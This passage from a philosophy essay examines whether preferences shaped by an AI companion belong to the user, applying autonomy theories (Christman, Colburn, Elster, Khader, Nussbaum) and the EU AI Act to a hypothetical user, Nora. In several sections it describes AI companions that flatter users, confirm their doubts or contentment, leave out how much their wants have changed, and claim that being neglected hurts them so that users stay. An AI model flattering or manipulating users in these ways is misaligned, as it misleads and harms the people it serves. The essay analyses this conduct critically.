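Christman's test can catch slow changes that Mele's account allows, but the result depends on how much of the history the person considers. Suppose Nora's wish for human company, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, starts at 80 and falls by 0.05 in each conversation with the companion. After 1,000 conversations, or about five a week for four years, it has fallen to 30. Suppose also that she would resist any shift of 5 points that she noticed.

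Each conversation shifts her preference by a hundredth of the amount she would resist. If she considers the shifts one at a time, she resists none of them, and each satisfies Christman's first condition. The total change is ten times the amount she would resist, so it fails that condition.

The verdict also depends on how we group the conversations. In blocks of 50, each block moves Nora by 2.5 and passes. In blocks of 100, each moves her by 5 and fails. What happened to her is the same either way, so a verdict that changes with block size can't show whether her preference is her own.

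Christman's wording supports judging the whole change. The 1991 condition concerns "the development" of a desire and depends on what the person would do when attending to "this process of development". Nora's present preference for the companion developed through the entire fall from 80 to 30, not just the last 0.05.

A person can resist a process only while it is happening, so one might argue that the condition must be applied to Nora at each moment along the way. That is a fair point about the word "resist", but it doesn't support the step-by-step verdict. By the hundredth conversation, about five months in, her wish has already fallen by 5. If she were attending to the process at that point, she would see how far her wish had fallen and would resist. She would miss the change only if she looked at nothing but the latest conversation, and that isn't attending to a process.

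Christman's rationality condition, which asks for transitive preferences, gives this reading some further support. If Nora doesn't mind any single drop of 0.05 on the way from 80 to 30 but does mind the whole drop, her attitudes fit poorly with transitivity. The support is weak, because transitivity concerns preferences, and not minding a tiny loss isn't the same as preferring it.

In the later versions, Christman says that the reflection should be "piecemeal". He means that Nora should examine one aspect of her character at a time, so that nobody has to step outside her whole self to pass the test. He doesn't suggest dividing the history of a single trait into separate conversations and examining each one alone. The 2009 version also requires an adequate description of that history. A bank customer who asks what happened to her savings might receive an accurate list of 1,000 withdrawals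 of five pence each, but the list is inadequate if it never mentions that £80 has become £30.

The 1991 test can give an implausible answer when it is applied to a whole change. A man who loved nightclubs at twenty might have been horrified to learn that by fifty he would want to be in bed by ten. He would have resisted that change if he had seen it coming, but it seems absurd to deny that his taste for early nights is now his own. The later test gives a better answer, because he can look back over all thirty years without feeling alienated from the result.

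But Nora can pass the later test in the same way. She can admit that she would have resisted the fall from 80 to 30 and still accept the result. The test requires her to consider the whole history, but she judges it as the person she has become.

### Who does the reflecting

The calculation so far has held Nora's standards fixed while her wish for company falls. Suppose instead that she gets used to the idea of having fewer people in her life. At first she would object to being 5 points below where she started, but this limit rises by 0.04 with each conversation. The change then doesn't reach her limit until the 500th conversation, when her wish has fallen to 55 and she is willing to be almost 25 points below her starting point. If the limit rises by 0.05, as fast as her wish falls, the change never reaches it, and she could review the whole history after every conversation without ever objecting.

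Weimer describes an extreme version of this problem, in which a manipulator makes the implanted values so central to a person's identity that she uses them to judge everything else and seldom judges the values themselves. Killmister defends Christman against such worries. She argues that someone who has absorbed only certain norms, such as patriarchal ideas about beauty, can test them against her other beliefs and values. If the norms survive, they have plausibly become authentically hers. If indoctrination supplied all of a person's values, critics must either accept that those values now make her who she is or believe in a true self that existed before any social influence. Most of Christman's critics reject the idea of such a self.

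Nora resembles the person who has absorbed only some of her norms. She had more than thirty years of family, school and work before she met the companion, and she can ask what her earlier self would think of how she spends her evenings now. Killmister's defence holds as long as Nora still has enough of her earlier standards after four years of conversation with the companion.

She may also reflect with the companion's help. She might naturally ask it whether their conversations have changed her, because it remembers many that she has forgotten. Its answer would supply the history that she must consider under Christman's test. The companion could describe four years of pleasant evenings and omit how much less she now wants to see anyone. It might also leave out its training on user ratings, which it may have no information about.

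The companion would then respond to her conclusion as well. Jain and colleagues found that some models, though not all, were more likely to agree with a user when given information about that user. If Nora begins by saying that she is happy as she is, or that she is worried, an agreeable companion will tend to confirm it, and she will mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

Whether a flattering adviser counts as a factor that inhibits reflection depends on how heavily Nora relies on it. Christman's examples don't include flattery. He describes distorting factors as guaranteeing a particular result, and most flatterers don't, since Nora can close the app. He also concedes that everyone's reflection is somewhat distorted. People find flaws in evidence that makes them look bad, and they remember selectively. If these habits don't disqualify a person's judgement, a companion that slightly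 encourages them shouldn't either.

However, Christman also lists an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. An adviser can limit those chances too. If Nora also consults other people, the companion's flattery makes her reflection worse without disabling it. But if she consults nobody else, and the companion reassures her whenever she expresses a doubt, she has almost no way to hear objections. Flattery should then count as an inhibiting factor, even if no single compliment has much effect.

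The 2009 version suggests a way to check, because it depends on what a person would conclude under a variety of conditions. Nora could think about her preference on holiday, with her sister, or with a chatbot that has no memory of her. If she accepts it only while talking to the companion, she doesn't pass the test.

Other settings can distort her answer too. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake them both. Likewise, a sister who tells Nora that an app has stolen four years of her life might cause alienation that a calmer account would not. Christman worried about this sort of accident in 1993, and it is another reason to ask Nora more than once and in more than one setting.

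### Nora's reaction to her own history

In variant A, where Nora had few people to befriend, the history includes the remote town, the night shifts and her failed attempts to meet people. On the 1991 test, her preference is hers only if she would have let her wish for friends fade if she had watched it happen. The later test is easier to pass. She already knows most of the story, and if she regrets it but wouldn't want to change how she turned out, like Christman's person with the restrictive upbringing, the preference is hers. It isn't hers if the same history would make her feel that she had only given up and want her old longing back. The lack of possible friends doesn't in itself count against ownership. Neither does the fact that she adjusted without noticing, which is what troubles the philosopher Ben Colburn.

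Christman and Frankfurt disagree most about Variant B, where the training favoured longer use. For Frankfurt, Nora's ignorance of the training made no difference. For Christman, an adequate description of how her preference formed has to include the training and the size of the change. If her standards stayed fixed while her wish fell from 80 to 30, the preference fails the 1991 test. On the later test, the result depends on how she would react to learning about the training. If she would feel that the company had taken something she valued from her, no longer enjoy the conversations, and want to be rid of her attachment to them, the preference isn't hers. It also wasn't hers last month, when she was content and didn't know about the training. If she would instead accept the training, saying that many good things in her life exist because somebody profits from them, the preference is hers,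 provided that she would also accept it without the companion there to reassure her.

In variant C, Nora decided to want friends less and used the companion to do it. She watched and directed the process, so she passes the 1991 test unless her decision involved self-deception about why she was miserable. Little about how the preference formed could surprise her now. If she later regrets what she did and can't recover her longing, she is in Alice's position. The preference is then still hers under the 1991 conditions, but not once Mele's addition is included. It also isn't hers under Christman's later test if her regret amounts to deep alienation.

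All these judgments about the later test depend on the assumption that a person's reaction to learning how her preference was formed can show whether it is her own, even though that process helped shape the person now reacting.

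## The view that hidden adjustment to limited options undermines ownership

Christman thinks a person can own a preference that grew out of having few options, provided that she could accept its history once she knew it. The political theorist Jon Elster and the philosopher Ben Colburn are less permissive. They think people sometimes adjust to a lack of options without noticing, and that this undermines their autonomy.

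### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes, so he declares that they are sour and gives up. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) used the story to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. They would have to say that the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them.

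Elster called this process *adaptive preference formation*. He thought it begins when people are frustrated by wanting many things they can't have, and that losing those wants relieves the frustration.

Other people may benefit from this adaptation without having caused it. Elster gives the example of subjects whose contentment with little suits their rulers. He argues that they adapt because frustration would be unbearable for them, not because it would be dangerous for the rulers. He therefore distinguishes adaptation from manipulation. Similarly, a company that makes money from lonely customers' contentment may not have caused it.

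Adaptation also differs from learning because it is reversible. Elster considers a farm labourer who is reluctant to leave the countryside but comes to prefer the city after moving there. Sending him back will restore his old preference if he has only resigned himself to city life, but not if he has learned what the city offers.

Contentment is therefore weak evidence that someone has what she would want if she had a choice. A study of American soldiers found more frustration over promotion in the services where promotion chances were good. Elster suggests this may be because good prospects free soldiers from adaptive preferences, so that they begin to want the promotions they had given up on. By the same reasoning, Nora might become less content in variant A if people her age moved to her remote town.

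### Changing one's wants on purpose

Elster contrasted adaptation with *character planning*, in which a person deliberately changes her wants to fit what is possible. Suppose a man doesn't get a promotion he wanted. He might tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking because he has changed his beliefs about the facts. He might decide that the top job wasn't worth having, as the fox did with the grapes. Or he might recognise his frustration and choose to enjoy the leisure that a lesser job leaves him. Elster, who cited the Stoics and Buddhists, regarded the last response as compatible with autonomy.

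Adaptation and character planning often differ in their results too. People who adapt tend to give up more than they have to. They also usually come to think less of what they can't have, whereas someone planning her character tries to see more good in what she can have. These are only tendencies, since someone could plan her character clumsily and give up too much.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, looked for a clearer distinction between the two processes. Both change a person's preferences in response to limited options, so if only adaptation is bad for autonomy, there must be a principled difference between them. He found three proposals for that difference in Elster's writing and rejected them all.

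Elster at one point calls adaptation a "purely causal process" and describes character planning as something people engineer through conscious strategies. Colburn replies that planning is causal as well. If a man resolves to enjoy his free time and then does, his resolution helped cause the change. Causation therefore can't distinguish planning from adaptation, unless Elster thinks planners are exempt from ordinary causation.

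Elster also says adaptation takes place behind a person's back, which suggests that the difference is whether the process is conscious. But people form most of their preferences unconsciously. Nobody has to cultivate a wish for lunch or sleep, and Colburn thinks a theory of autonomy on which such wants are defective would be far too austere.

The proposal that Colburn takes most seriously contrasts drives with meta-preferences. The fox's wants change because of a drive to reduce frustration, whereas a character planner acts on a preference about her own preferences. This would let Elster borrow Dworkin's account of autonomy. Colburn answers with Friedman's example of the wife who wants to have only obedient desires. Perhaps she wants this because her society offers so little to an independent woman. Her higher-order desire would then itself be an adaptation, but the proposal would class its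 effects on her other desires as character planning. Colburn also imagines someone who is always ravenous and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can get as much as possible. She is clearly planning her character, though an ordinary desire prompts her to do it.

Colburn sees a larger gap behind these failures. Elster admitted that he couldn't define autonomy, and treated it as whatever remains after removing the desires that irrational mechanisms have shaped. Using this idea of autonomy to explain why adaptation is bad is circular, because we need to know which mechanisms are bad before we can say what autonomy is.

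### Causes that work only while hidden

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. Deciding for oneself involves two conditions:

- **Endorsement.** If the person reflected on what to pursue in life, she would judge that certain things are valuable.
- **Independence.** Her reflection is, or would be, free from factors that limit the extent to which she is deciding for herself.

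The endorsement condition concerns a disposition, so a person can meet it without ever stopping to reflect. Colburn's example is a gifted geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without formally weighing it against music. She meets the condition because she knew she could have been a musician and could have explained her choice if asked.

The independence condition is vague until we know which factors threaten it. Colburn's partial answer is *covert influence*. A preference is under covert influence when its explanation must be hidden from the person, meaning that it would stop being the explanation if she were aware of it. Independence requires freedom from covert influence, though Colburn leaves open whether that is sufficient.

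He illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. People who came in not wanting ice cream want some by the interval, and they assume they want it because ice cream is nice. None of them would say they wanted it only because the cinema had flashed pictures of it at them.

If the cinema told the audience what it had done, some might still want ice cream. Colburn argues that the flashed pictures could then no longer fully explain a sincere preference for it. These people would either find other reasons for wanting it or disown the desire and experience it as an unwelcome craving.

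Colburn connects this to the authority people normally have when they explain why they want things. If someone asks him why he practises the harp, he might say that playing it well is valuable, and a friend explaining his practice would say much the same. But if a cult has brainwashed a woman, a friend explaining her devotion will ignore her claim to have seen the light.

The fox in the fable says that he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour. He couldn't go on saying so if he knew that his only ground for thinking them sour was that he couldn't reach them. According to Colburn, adaptive preference formation is always covert, while character planning, the deliberate shaping of one's own preferences, never is, because the planner knows what she is doing and why. If her own efforts failed, she could even ask an expert in hidden persuasion to change her preferences, since she would still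 know that she had decided to change them and why.

Luc Bovens (1992) argued in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning* that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences. In Colburn's summary, the fox changes his ranking of one particular thing without reconsidering what makes things of that type desirable. He might reject this bunch while still believing that ripe red grapes are delicious. A planner can also revise the reasons behind her ranking. Colburn reports David Zimmerman's objection that Bovens was wrong to focus on the content of preferences and so overlooked some important variants of adaptation. This objection seems fair, because a fox who went on to persuade himself that all grapes are vile would have more consistent preferences without being any more independent.

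Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, points out that people sometimes deliberately resign themselves to oppressive circumstances, and holds that this can also compromise their autonomy. A prisoner who trains himself to stop wanting to go outside knows how and why his preference changed. Colburn can say that the prisoner must also endorse the sort of person he is trying to become. But if he does, Colburn's conditions give no clear reason to deny that the new preference is his own.

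### Adjusting without a false reason

Colburn's claim that adaptation is always covert is harder to defend. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey (2010) argues that critics treat several different processes as if they were all like the fox's. The fox is irrational because he forms a belief about the grapes without evidence, which most people who give up on something don't do.

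Breakey describes a more sensible process, which he calls *Hellenistic adaptation* after the Stoics and Epicureans of that period. A person stops wanting something because wanting it, given her situation, was not making her happy. She doesn't have to believe that the thing is worthless. She may make the change very deliberately or hardly notice it. Breakey places most cases in between, such as people who tell themselves to get over a former lover or who burn their old photographs. He thinks this degree of awareness and effort is enough to start calling the result autonomous. Donald Bruckner also defends many adaptive preferences, arguing that people would endorse them on reflection.

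These cases don't fit Colburn's claim. Suppose a man's longing for a woman who left him fades over two years without his deciding to let it go. If a friend asks what happened, he can say that the longing was hopeless and was making him miserable. That may be the true explanation, and it stays true when he becomes aware of it. His preference adjusted to his limited options without his noticing, but the influence wasn't covert by Colburn's definition.

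Colburn could restrict "adaptive" to cases like the fox's, where a more flattering reason replaces the real one. That seems the best way to save his account, though it means that having few options threatens ownership much less often than Elster suggested. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen object separately that adaptation leads people away from things that are objectively good for them, which could happen even to a person who knew everything about how she adapted.

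### When an AI adds an option

The fox in Elster's example of the sour grapes had fewer options than he wanted. An AI companion gives its user an option she didn't have before, so it isn't obvious that Elster's idea applies to AI. Whether it does depends on whether she turned to the companion because she had no other company, whether she lost other company by using it, or whether she just found it easier than other company.

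A nurse who works nights in a remote town can't find friends and turns to an AI companion app. If she comes to think that friendship is overrated because she can't have it, her preference for the app is adaptive in Elster's sense. The app didn't cause her isolation, but it may make this change easier by giving her a pleasant substitute, or prevent it by relieving the frustration that would otherwise have driven it. She might also prefer the app on its merits. If she loses interest in it soon after likeable neighbours move in, her lack of friends probably explained her preference.

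Suppose a man with a full social life starts spending his evenings with an app. He turns down invitations until his friends stop sending them, and after two years he is awkward at parties. At first his liking for the app causes the gap in his social life, but later the gap may cause the liking, if he finds that he has nobody to ring and decides that he never enjoyed company much. His preference is adaptive only at that later stage. Elster saw a similar risk in people who restrict their own options on purpose, such as couples who marry partly to make it harder to leave. They choose the restriction because of what they want, but it may later change what they want. The man is worse placed than these couples because he never decided to restrict his options.

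How often this happens is an empirical question. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) offer causal hypotheses for others to test, including that companions could reduce people's autonomy and the quality of their human relationships, for example by jealously discouraging them from seeing others. They also note that friends pass on the influence of many people one has never met, so someone who loses a friend may also lose access to that friend's whole circle.

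Elster's mechanism depends on what a person believes she can have. A woman whose friends would be glad to hear from her could still stop wanting their company if she became convinced that nobody wanted her around. An AI that agreed with her gloomiest remarks about herself could strengthen that conviction.

An AI may also make a want easier to satisfy without removing other options. An AI companion answers at once, never cancels and is rarely in a bad mood. Someone with plenty of friends may drift towards it for those reasons, but this is not adaptation in Elster's sense. He argued that if a person wants to do something and knows she is free to do it and free not to, a lack of alternatives can't have shaped her want, though some other disreputable mechanism might have.

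Far too many preferences would count as adaptive if we said that friendship becomes less available as it becomes more trouble than the alternative. For example, a man who loses interest in baking after a good bakery opens on his street would then have an adaptive preference, though his is not a case of sour grapes. Breakey nonetheless allows something similar when he includes great sacrifice, as well as a low chance of success, among the reasons for giving up a want.

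Elster's concept of adaptive preferences doesn't cover people who drift towards whatever is easiest. A company that trains its AI on user ratings may affect users mainly in this way, by making the product pleasant. Covert influence is a broader idea than adaptation and might cover some of these cases.

### Covert or merely unnoticed

We apply Colburn's definition by asking whether the true explanation of a person's preference could still be the explanation if she knew about it.

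Personalisation usually passes this test because its influence doesn't depend on going unnoticed. Suppose a man likes his AI companion because it remembers that his mother is ill and asks how she is. He may never have thought about the memory feature, but if he did, he could say that he likes being asked, and this would still explain his preference.

Sycophancy is more likely to be covert. Suppose a woman shows her poems to a chatbot every week because she considers it a perceptive reader, but it praises everything she writes. She couldn't keep valuing it as a perceptive reader if she knew that. Another user might know that the chatbot flatters everyone and enjoy it anyway, so nothing covert explains his preference. The two users may receive identical replies, so inspecting the chatbot alone won't show whether its influence is covert.

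A user's ignorance of how a company trained its AI also doesn't settle whether the user's preferences are their own. If a restaurant keeps whichever soups bring customers back, a regular who learns of this policy can still order a soup because he likes its taste, even though the policy explains why it is on the menu. Similarly, training on ratings may explain why an AI companion's replies are pleasant, and someone may prefer the companion because of those replies, which don't become less pleasant when the person learns about the training.

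The case is different if training has produced replies that work by misleading people. Knox and colleagues cite reports of users who feel guilty about deleting or neglecting an AI companion, and of companions that say this hurts or frightens them. A user might believe she stays out of kindness, when she stays because the developer has found that such statements keep people talking. If she could no longer see staying as kindness once she knew this, the influence is covert.

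Colburn may also be too confident that awareness always changes the explanation. A gambler can know exactly how near misses on a slot machine keep him playing, and they may still keep him playing. He may not find better reasons to play or disown his wish to play. By Colburn's definition, a cause that keeps working once the person knows about it was never covert. Colburn could say that the gambler lacks independence for some other reason, since he left open whether freedom from covert influence is enough for it, but he doesn't say what that reason would be. Experiments would be needed to show how often people keep a want after being warned about what shaped it.

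### The prohibition in the EU AI Act

European law contains a similar idea. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The prohibition applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

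The ice-cream advertisements show that the prohibition doesn't test for ownership. If an AI system had placed them, they would plainly be a subliminal technique, and on Colburn's account they deprive the audience of independence. But the prohibition would probably not apply, because a tub of ice cream isn't a significant harm. Whether a want is someone's own doesn't depend on whether it leads to harm, though the harm requirement makes sense in a law that decides which products companies may sell.

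In another respect, the law is broader than Colburn's definition. The Act's preamble extends the idea of manipulation to techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. The prohibition could therefore cover a system that kept people using it the way a slot machine keeps a gambler playing, even if nothing about it was covert.

Slow changes in what people want are hard to fit into the Article because its final wording still refers to behaviour and decisions rather than preferences. Nora's case had no turning point, so a lawyer would struggle to name the decision the companion led her to make. In variant B, the word "purposefully" is another obstacle because nobody at the company meant to change what users want.

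### What Nora would say, and whether it is true

In variant A, where Nora had few people to befriend, whether her preference for the companion is her own depends on how she would explain it. If she would say that friends are more trouble than they are worth, but the real explanation is that she couldn't find any, she is in the fox's position and the preference is not her own. If she would say truthfully that she looked for friends, found none, and was tired of being unhappy about it, she can know the cause of her preference. The preference is then hers as long as she would also judge, on reflection, that her life with the companion has value. It makes no difference whether she noticed the change while it was happening.

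Nora may also still want friends. Breakey distinguishes adaptation from learned helplessness, in which a person keeps a desire but stops acting on it because she has learned from experience that nothing she does will help. If Nora has given up in this way, her preference hasn't changed, so there is no new preference that she might fail to own.

In variant B, possible friends live nearby. If Nora knows this, her preference isn't adaptive in Elster's sense, at least at first. It could become adaptive if four years of evenings with the companion have made her lose the friends or the confidence she once had. Her ignorance of the training doesn't make the influence covert. If she prefers the companion because its replies are pleasant, she could still prefer it for that reason after learning how they came to be pleasant. But the preference isn't hers if it rests on her belief that the companion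 understands her unusually well, when it has only been agreeing with her. Nor is it hers if she believes she stays for the conversation but really stays because the replies make leaving slightly hard, and that difficulty would no longer keep her there once she saw it. This view therefore gives less reason to object to the company's product than one might expect.

Variant C is character planning. Nora knew that she was trying to want friends less, and why, so the preference is her own if she endorses the ideal of needing friends less. She would own it even if the companion had used methods she couldn't detect, because she decided to use the companion for that purpose. Zimmerman's worry about self-abnegation has less force here than if she had made the same resolution in the remote town, where she had little choice.

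These verdicts depend on the claim that a preference is a person's own only if its real explanation could still hold if she knew it. This is too strict if it applies to how a preference began. Suppose a teacher came to love her work because her first pupils laughed at her jokes. They were only being polite, and she would have left if she had known that. After twenty years she loves teaching for other reasons, and it would be odd to say that this love isn't hers. Colburn's definition gives the right answer if it concerns what explains her love of teaching now. But Nora has also had four years to find her own reasons for preferring the companion, and neither she nor anyone else can easily tell whether those reasons now explain her preference.

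## The view that content and social conditions matter

Frankfurt, Christman and Colburn test preferences in different ways, but their tests are all *content-neutral*, meaning that no preference fails because of what it is a preference for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes the moral philosopher Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who might pass such tests. She wears the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and willingly moves to a new city for his job, counting her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. She seems to have no doubts about any of this, but many feminist philosophers think she still falls short of governing her own life. They explain this by what she prefers, or by the society where she came to prefer it.

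### Contentment as a measure of welfare

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum began with the more practical problem of how governments should decide whose lives most need improving. Asking people how satisfied they are can mislead a government, because people who have never had much often say they are satisfied.

Karavolas (2017), in *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy*, recounts Sen's example of a health survey in Calcutta. Many widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but hardly any widows did, though widows were traditionally among the worst-off people and lacked basic nutrition. A government that relied on these answers would have sent its doctors to the men. Karavolas objects that the widows were wrong about how healthy they were, and didn't prefer poor health to good health. If so, the example shows that people can misjudge their own welfare,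 but it doesn't show that the widows' preferences had adapted.

Nussbaum's cases come closer to showing that. In *Women and Human Development*, she describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but she also thought that women just had to put up with it. She didn't yet think of herself as having rights that her husband was violating. She eventually left him and now spends much of her time helping other women report violence to the police.

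*Subjective welfarism* is Nussbaum's term for the view that all existing preferences count equally in politics. She objects that someone who held this view would have accepted the abuse as Vasanti's lot for as long as Vasanti put up with it. She calls the opposite extreme *platonism*, the view that what people want is irrelevant to what is good for them. She rejects this too, because it ignores what people learn from experience.

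She supports this with the example of a village in Andhra Pradesh where the women were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They didn't protest, because they knew no other way to live. After a government programme encouraged them to question their conditions, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were much more discontented than before, so a satisfaction survey might have made the programme look like a failure, yet they were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back.

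Nussbaum mainly asks when existing preferences should guide basic political principles, such as those in a constitution. This is separate from whether a preference is a person's own. Vasanti's willingness to stay may have been her own on the generous version of Frankfurt's view, but it would still be a terrible reason for a state to tolerate domestic violence. Nussbaum doesn't always separate the two questions, since she also writes that fear, habit and low expectations deform people's wishes for their own lives. But her argument about policy doesn't require her to say whether those wishes are their own.

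Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, replies that this criticism relies on a questionable idea of preference. Baber argues that even if well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, it is easy to see why poor women in the Global South are badly off, since a woman who takes the best of several bad options may well prefer something nobody has offered her. This may be true of Vasanti, who always found the abuse painful. It fits the village women less well, because they saw nothing unhealthy in their conditions until the programme began.

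Giving people the facts might be enough to sort good preferences from bad ones. The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly considers the relevant facts and keeps the desires that survive. He discussed a letter to a newspaper advice column from a woman whose husband had grown up fatherless in the Depression. The man was now wealthy, but he still ate stale bread and bought second-hand clothes. Brandt thought that early deprivation had exaggerated the man's desire to save, and that the desire would weaken once he understood its cause.

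Nussbaum asks how anyone can call a desire for money or love exaggerated without some view of how much a person should want. This seems right, and it also applies to anyone who tells Nora she depends too much on her companion. Facts about how she spends her evenings don't determine how many evenings a person should spend with friends.

### Khader's definition

Serene Khader, a feminist philosopher, built a view of the good life into her definition of adaptive preferences. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book, quotes the definition, which has three parts. A preference is adaptive if:

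1. it is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
2. the person formed it under conditions that do not favour basic flourishing;
3. we believe she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

*Flourishing* means living well as a human being, and Khader deliberately keeps the idea vague and minimal. Suppose a girl in a poor family eats less than her brothers because everyone around her believes that girls deserve less. If she would want a full meal once she had enough food and had questioned that belief, her preference meets all three conditions. A rich man who starves himself to win a bet may harm himself just as much, but his preference doesn't meet the second condition.

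Khader drops most of what Elster considered essential. On her account, an adaptive preference can be rational and conscious, and the person may still value what she can't have as much as she did before. Khader also avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

She warns that outsiders can easily misread other people's choices. They may assume that someone prefers her situation when she is only making the best of it, or miss a trade-off that her circumstances force on her. For example, a woman may risk HIV because refusing unprotected sex would anger the husband whose income she depends on. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for a failure to live well.

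People could misread users of AI companions in the same ways. A nurse might prefer talking to friends but use an app because nobody else is awake at four in the morning. A man caring for a disabled son might choose an app because he can stop mid-sentence when his son needs him. Someone whose life looks lonely to his sister may be living well in a way she doesn't recognise.

Khader denies that people with adaptive preferences generally lack autonomy. The woman who risks HIV has weighed her options and made a reasonable choice among them. Khader adds that such people usually fail to seek their own good only in some areas of life. Nussbaum's example of Jayamma, a brick kiln worker, illustrates this, though Khader thinks Nussbaum overlooks the point. Jayamma accepted less pay than men who did lighter work, but she firmly defended her bodily integrity. Khader also fears that aid workers who judge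 women's preferences non-autonomous will encourage the women to abandon their existing values altogether.

The reviewer objects that this last argument draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about how to treat people. It might be wrong to tell a woman to abandon her culture even if some of her preferences were non-autonomous. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect Khader's other arguments, since a person who reasons carefully about a hard choice is governing herself in at least one important respect. So a preference can be adaptive in Khader's sense and bad for the person who has it, but still be her own.

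### Conditions outside the person

Veltman and Piper (2014), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, write that oppression limits people's options and deforms their desires. Philosophers who study these effects often defend *relational* accounts of autonomy, which treat people as shaped by their relationships and their society. Some hold only that bad social conditions can damage the abilities a person needs to govern herself. Others count good social conditions as part of autonomy itself, so that two women could think in exactly the same way and only the one in the freer society would be autonomous.

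Marina Oshana takes the second position. She defines autonomy as having actual power and authority over the matters that determine how one's life goes. Her main example is a woman living under the Taliban who can't support herself, travel without a male relative or decide how long her daughters go to school. Oshana says this woman isn't autonomous even if she endorses her way of life. She also says the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". In her view, a released prisoner who would rather be back in prison is autonomous, provided he can think rationally, because he now controls his own life.

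Oshana's account concerns a person's life as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether any particular preference is her own. The woman under the Taliban might love poetry, and the account doesn't imply that this love isn't hers. The account also gives little reason to worry about an AI companion that its user can delete, since she keeps her power over her work, home and money.

The philosopher Susan Brison holds that a person has less autonomy in a particular choice if she has too few significant options, however well she reflects. This would apply to anyone who prefers an AI companion but lives where there is nobody to befriend.

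Critics think these accounts make autonomy depend too much on circumstances. Diana Meyers points out that some people thrive on defying oppressive norms, and it would be odd to say that a woman who secretly teaches girls to read under such a regime isn't governing herself. Christman argues that Oshana has built an egalitarian political ideal into the definition of autonomy. Both criticisms are stronger against the claim that a person's preferences aren't her own than against the claim that she lacks control over her life.

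### Norms that are hard to question

Another explanation concerns the standards a person has absorbed from her society. Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who excels in her studies and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair and cosmetics. She may well pass Christman's 1991 test. Benson argues that the norms of beauty are so ingrained in her that she wouldn't have resisted them even if she had noticed herself absorbing them.

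Natalie Stoljar, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, holds that preferences based on oppressive norms of this sort are not autonomous. The student believes that her worth depends on her looks, and she has absorbed this idea so thoroughly that she can't recognise it as false. In *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) places Stoljar among philosophers who think autonomy requires the capacity to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to one's choices.

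Knutzen's best argument for such views is that content-neutral theories treat facts and values differently for no good reason. Suppose an advertiser deceives a woman into thinking that a cream will cure her eczema. Most people would doubt that her decision to buy it was fully autonomous. If years of advertising have instead taught her that she is worthless without the cream, her decision may count as fully autonomous under a content-neutral theory, though a mistake about her own worth is surely more serious than a mistake about what the cream does.

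This argument doesn't require a list of forbidden preferences. Knutzen illustrates this with Adam and Eve. On one possible theory, they are autonomous only if they refrain from eating the fruit; on another, only if they can appreciate the reasons for and against eating it. The second theory is more plausible because it allows that they could eat the fruit autonomously and still be wrong to do so, and people can govern themselves badly.

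Even so, someone has to decide which norms are false and who is unable to recognize that they are. Uma Narayan describes a community of Sufi women in India who live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. They acknowledge that these practices limit their education and movement, but they value the propriety and social standing that the practices signify. An outsider who concludes that the women can't recognize the custom's faults may be overlooking what they value in it.

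Andrea Westlund tries to avoid this difficulty by asking how a person responds to criticism. On her account, an autonomous person is ready to answer to others for the commitments that guide her actions. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One responds to other people's objections, even though they don't convince her, and the other doesn't. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous, though both have the same commitments. The Deferential Wife will almost certainly fail this test, because if anyone questions her deference, she will rely on her husband's reasons.

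Stoljar objects that the student might pass, since someone who has fully accepted the fashion industry's standards can defend them confidently. Westlund could reply that reciting a standard differs from responding to a challenge. This reply would exclude a student who only repeats what she has read in magazines, but not one who listens carefully, answers thoughtfully and is still mistaken about her worth. Westlund should probably accept that the second student's preference is her own, because Westlund's account is supposed to allow people to be wrong.

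### What an AI companion might leave undeveloped

Nussbaum asks what people are actually able to do and be, rather than how satisfied they are. Her list of central *capabilities* includes affiliation, which involves being able to live with other people and care about them, and practical reason, which involves being able to think critically about how to live. She wants governments to secure these capabilities without requiring people to exercise them. A hermit who could return to the village but chooses not to still has the capability of affiliation.

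Under this approach, the question about an AI companion is whether its user could still have friends if she wanted them. She needs people to meet, enough free time to meet them, and some confidence and practice, which she may lose if her companion never gets bored or needs a favour. Spending many hours with an app is compatible with affiliation if it leaves these things intact. It might even improve them, for example if a shy man rehearses a difficult conversation with the app and then has it with his brother.

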